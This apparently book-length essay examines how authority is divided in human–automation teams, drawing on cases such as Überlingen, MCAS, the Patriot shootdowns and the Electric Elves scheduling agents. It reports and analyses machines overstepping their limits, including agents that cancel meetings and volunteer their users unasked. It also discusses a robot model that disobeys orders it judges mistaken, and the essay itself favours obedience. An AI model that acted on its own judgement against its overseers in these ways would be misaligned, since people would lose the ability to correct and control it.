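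#### Replacing the picture with an explanation

In a second study with 12 participants, Mercier and colleagues replaced the camera picture for 4 seconds with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base". Ten participants handed back control at once. The other two took 26 and 50 seconds.

The 2011 paper compares the two conditions, with participants randomly assigned to each. In one, the camera picture vanished for 1 second, the explanation appeared alone for 3, and then the picture returned with the explanation on top for another 3. The robot stood still throughout. Eight of 12 participants persisted without this treatment, and one of 11 with it. If the treatment had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 1% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The treatment probably helped in this situation, but 23 participants are too few to tell by how much.

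Without the explanation, 10 of 14 people persisted in the first paper, 8 of 12 in the second and 9 of 13 in the third. Exactly four people let the robot go in each paper, which suggests that the papers may report largely the same participants with one or two left out. It is therefore safest to count them as one experiment rather than as separate confirmations. Ten of 14 is 71%, but with so few people the true share could reasonably lie between 45% and 88%.

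No group received the explanation while the camera picture stayed visible, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the blank screen. The blank screen probably contributed, because nine of the 11 participants looked elsewhere within the first second, before the explanation appeared. Dehais and colleagues argue that another alarm wouldn't have helped people who couldn't stop looking at the picture, but they tried only visual warnings, and a loud noise might have worked just as well.

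Heart rates also rose by about 11 beats per minute above resting level in the group without the explanation, and by less than 2 in the group with it. The researchers take this as a sign of lower stress in the second group, but it may be partly because most of that group had stopped driving.

Because the researchers staged the battery failure, the robot was always right to go home. They had taught everyone to let it do so immediately when the battery was low, and everyone had practised this once. This makes the persistence more striking and gives the experiment a clear right answer, but a real battery sensor can be faulty. A blank screen would then interrupt an operator who was doing the right thing, possibly at a dangerous moment, and an aircraft can't always stop and wait for the picture to return. Dehais and colleagues recommend the method only as a last resort, in highly hazardous situations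 where ordinary alerts have failed.

#### The two who understood and refused

The two participants who kept control for 26 and 50 seconds had looked at all three signs. They told the researchers that they understood the conflict but wanted to stay near the targets because they thought the battery would last long enough.

The explanation made these operators aware of a disagreement they hadn't noticed. They and the machine still made different predictions about the battery, and perhaps valued the target differently. More explanation of the same kind wouldn't have changed their minds. An estimate such as "4 minutes of power left, 3 minutes to base" might have, or it might have shown that they were right to stay a little longer. They broke the rule they had learned, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they were wrong about the battery, because the experimenter had staged the failure.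 If the estimate didn't settle the disagreement, the team would need a rule about whose decision stands.

### When a surprise may be correct

In Toulouse, the robot's behaviour was surprising but correct. The operator of a real machine has to consider that surprising behaviour may be the result of a fault. Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, describes this problem from his work as a US Air Force test pilot. He was the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A and stood ready to override its software during tests. He had been trained to stop when a machine surprised him. But the software is meant to find solutions that the operator may not have thought of, so its behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected".

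In the first live flight with this software, the jet had to hold an altitude and airspeed while staying inside an area on the map, so it only had to choose which way to turn. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search commanded a heading the team had planned beforehand, which reduced the risk of another unexpected turn and a collision.

Search wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising agents, by which he means software that chooses its own way of carrying out a task. His case goes roughly like this:

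1. Existing procedures treat a surprise as a malfunction, which makes sense for software that follows fixed rules.
2. Agents will sometimes surprise their operators by doing something useful.
3. Operators without other guidance will fall back on intuition under stress and reject whatever they don't understand. The Air Force would then have paid for improvisation that its pilots don't allow.
4. Nobody can write a rule for each surprise in advance, and advice to "expect the unexpected" is too vague to use. So operators need a common way to judge them, which applies to every aircraft that runs the same software.

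The manual would rate a task by how hard it is for the agent, which may differ from how hard it is for a person. If one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot makes a small adjustment, but an agent trained on rectangular areas may have trouble with the new shape. The manual would express the risk as a probability, based partly on simulator tests of how reliably the agent performs each task. It would also account for how much attention the operator can spare. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to send a command only once every five minutes, so a task that needs frequent commands should get a worse rating.

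The claim about fixed rules is weaker than it looks. Ressac was following its flight plan when its crew concluded that it had failed. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, found a similar reaction among ten light-aircraft pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had just spent over an hour learning and practising the autopilot's rules, and knew that they would face abnormal situations. At one point the autopilot levelled off instead of descending as ordered, because its rules required this near the aircraft's maximum speed. Of the pilots who faced this, only one reported understanding why, and the others said that the autopilot had failed. So operators probably need help with surprises from ordinary automation too.

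Search's live example also doesn't support the second premise very well, because the surprising turn was a bad one. His examples of useful surprises, such as a drone that distracts an enemy from the pilot, are hypothetical. They are plausible, but what an operator should do depends a lot on how often they happen.

#### What an operator can judge in seconds

Suppose that out of 1,000 manoeuvres in some task, 20 are correct but surprise the operator, and one is faulty and surprises them as well. A surprising manoeuvre is then faulty with probability p = 1/21, or about 5%. Let L be the expected harm from letting a faulty manoeuvre continue, and C the cost of overriding a correct one. The operator should override if

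p × L > (1 − p) × C

which, with these numbers, means that L has to be more than 20 times C. If a drone cuts the corner of an empty patrol area, the operator should probably leave it alone. If it turns towards another aircraft, they should override it, even though the turn is 95% likely to be correct, because a collision is far more than 20 times as bad as a spoiled manoeuvre.

This supports Search's wish for probabilities, but it also means that an operator often needs to know only roughly how bad it would be if the machine were wrong, not whether it is wrong. They can often judge this from a map, by checking whether the aircraft is heading towards a person, a hillside, another aircraft or the edge of its permitted area. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require them to understand the software.

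Operators can also check which mode the aircraft is in and who has control, which would have helped most of the Toulouse participants. If the machine displays a reason, they can compare it with other evidence, but this is useful only if that evidence is independent. A single false reading from a faulty battery sensor could send the robot home, turn the icon orange and produce a convincing explanation.

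Nobody can work out in seconds whether the agent's training covered the present conditions, so someone has to assess this beforehand and reduce it to a number or colour the operator can read at a glance. Search suggests a heatmap of the agent's reliability at different tasks, but concedes that the figures may mislead if the sensors perform worse in combat than in training, and that a bug in the latest software update can undo any amount of good training.

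#### The cost of waiting

Waiting usually brings better evidence. In an empty patrol area it may cost nothing. Over the strip, the ground operator has only 10 seconds.

The simulator study gives some idea of how long people take to respond. In another situation, a gust of wind briefly pushed the aircraft over its maximum speed. The autopilot disconnected, but the speed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm, and the aircraft climbed past its intended altitude. All ten pilots noticed that something was wrong, and they only had to press the autopilot button to fix it. Five took a relevant action within 10 seconds, and the other five took 18 to 37 seconds. Three of the ten never brought the situation under control.

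The tasks are different, so the comparison is loose. But if Survey 1 turned towards the helicopter from 1,100 metres away and the two aircraft closed at 60 metres per second, they would be 20 metres apart when the ground operator responded 18 seconds later.

Search's response to the bad turn avoids much of this downside. He sent the jet to a heading the team had already chosen, which he could do without first diagnosing the fault. The wildfire team could similarly agree on a holding area for Survey 1, away from the helicopter's route. Sending it there would give the operator time to find out whether the surprising turn was correct, though if it was, the team would lose a set of photographs. Search warns that combat won't offer the controlled conditions of a test flight, so a heading that was clear at take-off may not stay clear.

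A manual that encourages tolerance could also make operators too slow to stop a fault. If they learn that 20 out of 21 surprises are harmless, they may stop checking. Search recommends that the guidance state what operators are responsible for as conditions change. This seems necessary, because otherwise an operator who followed the advice and let a faulty turn continue could easily take the blame.

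### Comparing decision cycles at the design stage

It is better to find such conflicts while engineers are still designing the system than when someone has only 10 seconds to resolve them. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to do this. It describes both the person and the machine with an OODA loop, a cycle of four stages: observe, orient (make sense of what one has observed), decide and act. The two loops run side by side, possibly at very different speeds, and analysts look for problems at the points where the loops exchange information.

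The worked example is an imaginary air traffic control tool that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft had declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload missed an opportunity to land it earlier.

The analysts draw the activities of the controller and the software in separate lanes. When an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, both assess the traffic and work out where to fit the aircraft in. The controller then chooses between their own plan and the software's recommendation. The analysts then mark each arrow that crosses from one lane to the other. One arrow runs from the software's decision, a new landing order, to the controller's observation of it.

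They then ask a standard set of questions about this arrow. How often is the machine's output acceptable? Do its errors follow a pattern? Does the same input always give the same output, and does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? Does the software provide a confidence level, and does it work in conditions near the limits of what its designers planned for? Will the person use the output as the designer intended?

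The general answers now have to be made specific to the task. "The output is unstable" becomes "the recommended order keeps changing". "The output is hard to understand" becomes "the recommendation makes no sense to the controller" or "the recommendation takes too long to work out".

Finally, the analysts trace each failure to its causes and effects. Larwood and colleagues do this for the recommendation that makes no sense. Its causes may include unusual traffic data, or small changes in the data that keep rearranging the order. The controller immediately loses the time the tool was supposed to save. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the tool even when it is right, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. Possible remedies include a warning when the traffic approaches the limits of what the software can handle, better training, and a check for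 controllers who accept or reject recommendations in an unusual pattern.

The controller and the software can also come to disagree when the software updates its recommendation faster than the controller can check it. Suppose the software updates every 5 seconds and the controller needs 15 seconds to check a recommendation. By the time the controller is satisfied with the landing order A-B-C, the software has updated three times and may now recommend B-A-C. If a single button approves the current recommendation, the controller may approve B-A-C without having examined it. The controller then expects a different landing order from the software, and the controller's display and the software's log may show no error.

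Designers could keep each recommended order on the screen until a new one is better by a fixed margin. Larwood and colleagues mention this kind of remedy, called hysteresis, for outputs that flip back and forth. The delay gives the controller time to think, but an order that stays on the screen longer is also more likely to be out of date. Pressing the button should therefore approve one particular order, and the software should reject the approval if that order is no longer safe.

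Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with the landing example, but they don't show that analysts who use the method find more conflicts than analysts who don't. They present their questions as a starting point rather than a complete list.

The simulator study by Pizziol and colleagues is better evidence that design-stage analysis can work, though it used a different method. They modelled the pilot and the autopilot with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark the current state of each part of a system. One token marks the autopilot's actual mode, and another marks the mode the pilot has reason to believe it is in. When the autopilot changes mode without the pilot noticing, only the first token moves. Any later step that needs both tokens in matching places can then never happen, and designers can search the diagram for these blocked steps.

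The search found three risky mode changes, and each caused trouble in the simulator. The most dangerous came just after take-off, when air traffic control told the pilots to level off because another aircraft was approaching, but the autopilot began to climb again to avoid flying too fast. Only one of the nine pilots who faced this conflict resolved it. Seven or eight of the others (the paper gives both figures) never noticed it.

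Pizziol and colleagues can't guarantee that their model finds every conflict. The model also didn't show which conflicts pilots would miss. The researchers had to test people in a simulator to learn that pilots almost always missed the climb towards another aircraft but usually corrected the disconnected autopilot.

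## Whose decision should prevail

Two of the Toulouse participants knew why the robot was going home and kept it near the target anyway. Better information may not end a disagreement like that. A team can settle it with a precedence rule, which sets in advance whose decision stands when two members disagree. The rule can favour the human or the machine, or it can depend on the case.

The best reason to favour the human is that a machine often can't detect that its own inputs are wrong. Robots with the same faulty battery sensor will all return to base unnecessarily, whereas a person may have other evidence, such as having seen a mechanic fit a new battery that morning. The person usually also has to answer for the outcome, which is unfair if they weren't allowed to change the decision.

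The best reason to favour the machine's decision is that teammates depend on it. Two machines can coordinate matching manoeuvres in less than a second, but this is of little use if an operator on either side departs from the plan. An operator who overrules the machine can ruin the joint plan even if they have better information about their own aircraft.

A rule that depends on the case can draw on both arguments, since people and machines are good at different decisions. Its weakness is that all members of the team must also identify the same case. If the software has precedence "in an emergency", the operator and the software can classify the same situation differently. The condition therefore has to be something both can detect, such as an alarm that sounds in both places.

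### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots and a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard were both flying at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Their paths crossed at right angles, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the events almost second by second.

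Both aircraft had TCAS, a device that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft every second. It first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew about another aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. If both devices are running, they coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
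|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | The controller begins to order a quick descent to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | Advisory to descend | Advisory to climb; in the same second, the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 34 | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend | |
| 33 | | The copilot points out the advisory; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
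| 30 | | The pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the order, and the instructor acknowledges it |
| 27 | | The pilot pushes the nose down again |
| 22 | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 13 | The crew reports its descent to Zurich | |
| 8 | | Advisory to climb faster; the copilot points it out again |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

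The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard, because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Each aircraft had descended 1,110 feet since the advisories. If either had stayed level while the other descended as it did, they would have passed about 1,110 feet apart. So the controller's order might well have worked if the Boeing's crew had ignored their advisory, although the BFU found that the order came too late to guarantee the prescribed separation. The advisories would have worked if the Tupolev had climbed.

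The Tupolev crew had reasons to follow the controller over the advisory. The controller's order came seven seconds before the advisory, so the crew was already acting on it. According to Flight International, the Tupolev's flight manual, Russian regulations and the TCAS manufacturer's guidance all ranked a controller's instructions above an advisory. The copilot who objected was sitting behind the pilots and had no official function on the flight, while the man who answered him was in command.

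FlightGlobal reported that the controller was doing a job that needed at least two people, and that his conflict warning system was down for maintenance. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, argues that the BFU paid too little attention to how the Swiss organisation had prepared for that maintenance. A common precedence rule would probably have saved both aircraft, even though it wouldn't have fixed these problems.

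### Why the advisory outranks the controller

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to follow advisories even against a controller's instructions. Pilots must now do so at once, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) by FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator. There are exceptions for more basic dangers such as hitting the ground.

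This is a narrower kind of machine precedence than it sounds. A pilot usually still flies the manoeuvre, and the person who loses authority is the controller. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must not try to change its path until the crew reports that it is returning to its clearance. That instruction appears in EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), which the European air traffic organisation was already preparing when the aircraft collided. The bulletin also contains most of the argument for the rule:

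1. The two advisories are complementary.
2. Each is safe only if both crews comply.
3. There is no time left to negotiate a different solution.
4. So each crew should follow its advisory, whatever the controller says.

EUROCONTROL adds that TCAS has fresher data. It updates every second, while a controller's radar at the time updated every 4 to 10 seconds, and the altitude on the controller's screen could lag by up to 500 feet.

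#### Are the advisories complementary?

The argument from coordination applies directly only when both crews receive a resolution advisory (RA). Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. In 912 of 1,084 encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so the argument applies directly to about one encounter in six.

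There is still a good reason to comply in the other five. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the technology, cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when only one aircraft has it. But this reason depends on the quality of the advice, and it would be weaker if the controller had much better information than the device.

Coordination between two aircraft can also create a conflict with a third. In one near miss that EUROCONTROL describes, the crew of a Boeing 737 received an advisory to climb but followed a controller's instruction to descend. The crew of the other aircraft, an ATR 72, were correctly descending when they received an advisory to descend faster. This brought them into conflict with a previously uninvolved aircraft 2,000 feet below the ATR's original level.

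#### Do both crews have to comply?

This premise is too strong. EUROCONTROL calculates that if both crews in the same near miss had responded correctly, each would have contributed 300 feet of separation, for a total of 600. One crew responding correctly would therefore have produced 300 feet if the other aircraft had stayed level. In another case, a Boeing 737 near its maximum altitude could climb only about 100 feet, but even that helped.

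The danger is that a crew manoeuvres in the opposite direction. EUROCONTROL describes a pilot who thought he was too high to climb, descended instead, and met the other aircraft coming down. Its bulletin tells pilots who doubt that they can climb to at least stay level. The weaker premise that going the wrong way can cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre is enough for the argument.

#### Is there no time?

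At Überlingen, 36 seconds passed between the TCAS advisories and the collision. That was long enough for the Tupolev's crew to disagree and for its pilot to reverse his input twice. But a negotiation would have had to include two cockpits and the control room on one radio frequency, and the controller's first order alone took almost eight seconds to transmit. TCAS allows a pilot five seconds to start responding. So the premise that there is too little time to negotiate seems right, even before considering how time spent resolving a disagreement affects the rest of the team.

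The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute and a half before the first warning. They could have used that time to agree on how to respond to an advisory, but nobody knew there would be a conflicting order.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots follow advisories much less reliably than the rule requires. Michalski and Drozdowski used two methods to assess 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Pilots followed 37.9% of them by the strict method, which checks whether the aircraft had reached the required climb or descent rate after eight seconds.

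Even a textbook pilot just misses the strict method's deadline, taking five seconds to react and another 3.1 to reach 1,500 feet per minute from level flight. The second method requires only the rate achievable in the time, and puts compliance at 55.0%. In another 31.4% of cases, the aircraft moved in the right direction but too slowly. Results were worse for "climb" and "descend", the advisories most like those at Überlingen, where correct compliance never exceeded 33% under either method, even after 16 seconds.

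In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international controllers' federation (IFATCA) reports a more alarming figure, with 34% of pilots manoeuvring in the opposite direction. That figure comes from an early edition of the same research and relies on the strict method, which Michalski and Drozdowski now suspect over-counts these cases. Their second method puts opposite responses to "climb" and "descend" at around 5%.

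Even a 5% error rate matters when two crews have to act together. If each crew independently had a 5% chance of going the wrong way, at least one would do so in 9.75% of paired encounters (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975).

Following the advisory is still much the better choice for a crew, even though compliance is low and it can't count on the other crew to do its part. If a crew has an advisory to climb, climbing helps whether the other crew descends or stays level. It hurts only if the other crew climbs too, against its own advisory, and this is rare. For "climb" and "descend" advisories, roughly 70% of crews at least start to move in the right direction.

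Crews have also switched from following an advisory to obeying a controller despite a written rule. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had started to follow its advisory but then obeyed the controller instead, according to a news summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

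Michalski and Drozdowski recommend that airlines monitor their crews and give them feedback, but they didn't study why pilots fail to comply. Aircraft makers can also automate the crew's response to alerts. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes, among other things, a function that links TCAS to the autopilot.

### Aircraft without a pilot aboard

TCAS was designed for aircraft with a pilot on board. The newer ACAS X includes versions for large uncrewed aircraft, for small ones, and for both crewed and uncrewed helicopters. TCAS can only order vertical manoeuvres, while the versions for large uncrewed aircraft and helicopters can also order turns, which helps close to the ground, where there may be no room to descend. TCAS doesn't issue resolution advisories at low altitude, as *AIRHILT* (2025) points out, so it would be little help to a helicopter and a survey drone above a burning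 ridge.

For uncrewed aircraft, the newer systems also show the remote pilot how to stay well clear of other traffic before they issue any collision advisory. If they do issue one, designers can let the aircraft carry it out without waiting for the remote pilot, whose data link may be slow.

Automatic execution would largely solve the compliance problem, but it would also remove the person who might notice a bad advisory. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* mentions occasional reports of advisories issued with no credible threat nearby, or even directing the aircraft towards the threat. Investigators must then establish whether the device really failed. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) warns that automatic execution can make falsified data more dangerous, because several systems may respond to it at once and set off hazardous oscillations. But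 a crew that ignores half of its advisories is a poor safeguard against this. It would be better to check the data independently before the aircraft moves.

### When the machine was wrong

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed after software repeatedly pushed its nose down, the first of two such crashes. In both cases, the human operators nominally had final authority.

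#### The Patriot batteries

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired, killing both airmen. The crew had the authority to hold fire and, according to the British inquiry, about a minute to decide. The Tornado did not reply to the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery lacked some of the communications that would have given it a wider picture, and its crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

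The operators therefore had the authority to overrule the machine but little independent evidence to justify doing so. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, may have contributed. But a more sceptical crew would have had to risk their lives by overruling the machine on a guess.

On 2 April, another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified his jet as a ballistic missile. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be readied but never gave an order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew had the authority to prevent the launch, but they would have had to know that readying the launchers would allow the battery to fire without a further order.

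A US Defense Science Board task force noted that the campaign involved about 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system mistook just 1 sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so about 30% of its missile reports would be false. A classifier that correctly identifies friendly aircraft 99.99% of the time can therefore still be too unreliable to justify firing when it reports a missile.

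#### The 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS, a program that used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors, responded by adjusting the tail to push the nose down.

The pilots had final authority and could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switch. In this mutual preemption, control of the tail passed back and forth between the pilots and MCAS. In the Indonesian crash, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly.

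The pilots could have stopped MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the tail's motor. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had done so and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the bad sensor had set off several other warnings, so the crew of the fatal flight had to diagnose a program they had never heard of. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. A congressional inquiry later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

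By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had described how to respond, and the crew cut power to the motor that moves the tail. They then had to move the tail with a hand wheel, which was very hard to turn because the aircraft was flying so fast. Flight data indicate that the crew restored power and that MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The pilots had authority and at least some of the knowledge they needed, but they weren't strong enough to move the tail by hand.

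None of these cases shows that human precedence works badly when the humans have what they need to use it. They are also poor evidence against TCAS, because no other aircraft's safe manoeuvre depended on MCAS, so the pilots could have overruled it with almost no harm to anyone else. The cases do show that designers shouldn't rely on a human veto to protect against a bad sensor unless they have checked that a person can recognise the fault in time and physically act on it.

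### Should a robot obey an imperfect human?

The precedence rules described so far are fixed. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that decides whether to obey each order. The robot shares the human's goals but doesn't know exactly what they are, and has to learn them from the orders.

Each possible action has certain features. For Survey 1, these might be how much of the strip it photographs, how far it stays from the helicopter and how much battery it saves. The human gives each feature a weight, and the value of action a in situation s is the weighted sum

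R(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a)

where φ lists the features and θ the weights. Only the human knows θ. The human makes mistakes, but bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. In the simplified version, where each decision is independent of the next, the probability of ordering action a is proportional to

exp(R(s, a) / β)

The human almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero and chooses at random when β is very large. For example, with β = 2 and two possible actions worth 10 and 8, the human orders the better one about 73% of the time.

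The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and then takes the action that looks best under its estimate. Milli and colleagues measure its obedience (the probability that it does what the human ordered) and its autonomy advantage:

Δ = expected value of what the robot does − expected value of what the human ordered

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero. If a robot's model of the human is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it should obey every order only if the human never makes a mistake. This is because each order is a noisy clue to what the human wants, and a robot that has seen a hundred orders can recognise the occasional slip. If the ground operator has kept Survey 1 well away from the helicopter all morning and then types a waypoint right beside it, the software might reasonably conclude that the waypoint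 was a typing error.

In the simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It had more to gain in the long run when the human was more erratic, but it also took longer to learn from that human's orders.

#### A robot with the wrong model

These results change if the robot's model of the human is wrong. For example, the robot may assume the wrong value of β, which describes how error-prone the human is. This doesn't affect the actions of a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the weights that make the observed orders most probable, because a wrong β scales all the weights up or down together and the same action still ranks highest. The theoretically optimal robot is more fragile because it also uses prior beliefs about the weights, and a wrong β can change how much it relies on the orders relative to those beliefs.

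The problem is worse if the robot's software leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose the operator sends Survey 1 to a valley where it gets poorer photographs and uses more battery, to relay the radio of a crew that has lost contact. If the software accounts only for photograph quality and remaining battery, and assumes that more of each is better, no weights it considers possible can explain the order, so it will treat the order as a mistake and disobey. In the simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and their advantage over blind obedience could become negative.

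Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still outperformed a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of including too many features.

They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate should follow almost any first order, if some possible set of weights would make that order the best choice. So the robot can obey every order at first (the first ten in the simulation) and count how often its own calculation, based on each order alone, would have led it to obey. If the rate is well below 100%, the robot is probably missing a feature and should go on obeying. In the simulations, this largely protected the robots with missing features and did little harm to the others.

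The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. This seems sensible, though the evidence consists of theorems and simulations with artificial preferences. The model assumes that the human and the robot see the same situation, so it doesn't cover an operator with an outdated map. It also leaves out teammates. At Überlingen, a crew could have been right about its own aircraft and still hit another one by doing something the other crew didn't expect.

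### Machines that refuse

A robot in this model replaces the human's order with its own action. A machine can also refuse an order without taking over the decision. Milli and colleagues give the civilian example of a self-driving car, which should yield when its owner takes over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) breaks the decision to refuse into five questions that a robot can check in turn. Does it know how to do the task? Is it physically able to? Can it do the task now, given its other goals? Does the person have the authority to order it? Would the action break a rule or cause harm? The robot has a reason to refuse if the answer is no to any of the first four or yes to the last, and it can tell the person which reason applies.

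Knowing the reason for a refusal helps the person decide what to do next. If the incident commander sends Survey 1 a route and the software refuses it because only the ground operator may set it, the commander can call the operator. If the software refuses a route because it would cross the helicopter's path, the operator can pick another route or check where the helicopter really is. Without a reason, they would have to guess, much like the Ressac crew.

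Refusals on grounds of harm are the hardest to justify, because the software has to judge what will happen and can be wrong in the ways Milli and colleagues describe. Researchers are now trying to measure this judgement. *When Robots Say No* (2025) introduces a benchmark for "empathic ethical disobedience", which suggests that the manner of a refusal matters as well as its correctness.

When the team can repair the harm, a sensible compromise is to let the operator confirm the order after reading the reason for the refusal. A typing error then causes a delay of a few seconds, and an operator who wants to relay the lost crew's radio can still do so. When nobody can undo the harm, designers may decide that no confirmation is enough, as with automatic systems that pull a fighter jet away from the ground. Refusing an order in the air always has consequences too. If Survey 1 refuses to turn, it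 keeps flying straight, and somebody has to check that the path ahead is safe.

### How sure should the operator be?

Suppose the ground operator and Survey 1's software disagree, exactly one of them is right, and doing the right thing is worth V to the team. Overruling the software costs the operator's teammates c, for example because Survey 2 has to change its plan. Let p be the probability that the operator is right. If she overrules the software, the team can expect pV − c. If she lets it continue, the team can expect (1 − p)V. She should prevail if

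pV − c ≥ (1 − p)V

which is the same as

p ≥ 1/2 + c/(2V)

With V = 10 and c = 2, her decision should prevail if she is at least 60% likely to be right. If overruling the software carried no penalty, 50% would be enough.

The formula also offers a simple explanation of the Überlingen collision. When another crew is already carrying out its half of a paired manoeuvre, the harm from overruling the device can exceed the benefit of being right. With V = 10 and c = 12, the threshold is 110%, so no level of confidence would justify overruling the device. Overruling MCAS would not have harmed the pilots' teammates, so the pilots needed only to be more likely right than wrong.

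#### What the formula omits

The most important omission is that the two possible mistakes are usually not equally bad. Let V₁ be what the team gains from following the operator if she is right, and V₂ what it gains from following the software if the software is right. The threshold becomes

p ≥ (V₂ + c) / (V₁ + V₂)

If the operator wants a few more photographs (V₁ = 10) while the software is trying to avoid a collision (V₂ = 1,000), then with c = 2 she needs to be more than 99% sure. If the software turns Survey 1 towards the helicopter and she wants to stop it, the values are reversed, and a chance of about 1.2% is enough.

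The formula also assumes that exactly one side is right. Often either plan would work if everyone followed it, as at Überlingen, or neither would work and the team should do something else. The formula takes p as given, but the operator's confidence may be badly calibrated, and the software's may come from the same faulty sensor that caused the disagreement. The teammates bear c, so an operator who can't see what they are doing will probably underestimate it.

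Nobody will work this out in 10 seconds, so the team would have to do it before take-off and turn the answer into a simple rule. For example, the software's decision might stand whenever Survey 1 is within 2 kilometres of the helicopter, and the operator's otherwise, except near terrain. At a closing speed of 60 metres per second, Survey 1 would reach the 500-metre limit 25 seconds after coming within 2 kilometres.

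But if the operator's map is 20 seconds old, it will show the aircraft 1,200 metres further apart than they are. When the software takes precedence at 2 kilometres, the map will show 3.2, and the operator will think the decision is still hers. The rule would work better if the software sounded an alarm in the operator's truck when it took precedence, so that both relied on the same measurement.

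## When authority should change hands

A precedence rule settles whose decision stands, but it doesn't help when nobody makes a decision. Suppose Survey 1 reaches the edge of the airspace above the strip and asks the ground operator for permission to enter. The operator is studying Survey 2's photographs and doesn't answer, so Survey 1 waits outside. The helicopter can't drop its water without recent photographs, so it circles with a full load. The fire keeps climbing, even though no two members disagree and none of them has broken a rule.

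*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the same failure in a much safer setting. The researchers' group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves, which gave each person a software agent, Friday, that could postpone meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. An early version learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while everyone else sat waiting in the meeting room.

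The researchers then let Friday decide if the user didn't answer within five minutes. This got people out of the meeting room, but it caused other problems. When the time ran out, one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third correctly applied a rule it had learned and postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

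A transfer of authority passes a decision or a control from one team member to another during a task. Friday's first version made only one transfer, and its second version always made the same two. Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan the whole sequence of transfers in advance, including changes to the team's plan that allow more time for a better decision.

### Strategies instead of single transfers

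Six symbols define the problem. The wildfire column below assumes the helicopter is coming back early but is still a few minutes away.

| Symbol | Meaning | Office meeting | Wildfire team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent that needs a decision | Friday | Survey 1's software |
| α | The team's joint activity | Holding the meeting | Dropping water on the strip |
| ρ | The agent's role in it | Getting its user there on time | Photographing the strip |
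| ≍ | The coordination constraints | Everyone arrives together | 500 metres of distance, and photographs less than three minutes old |
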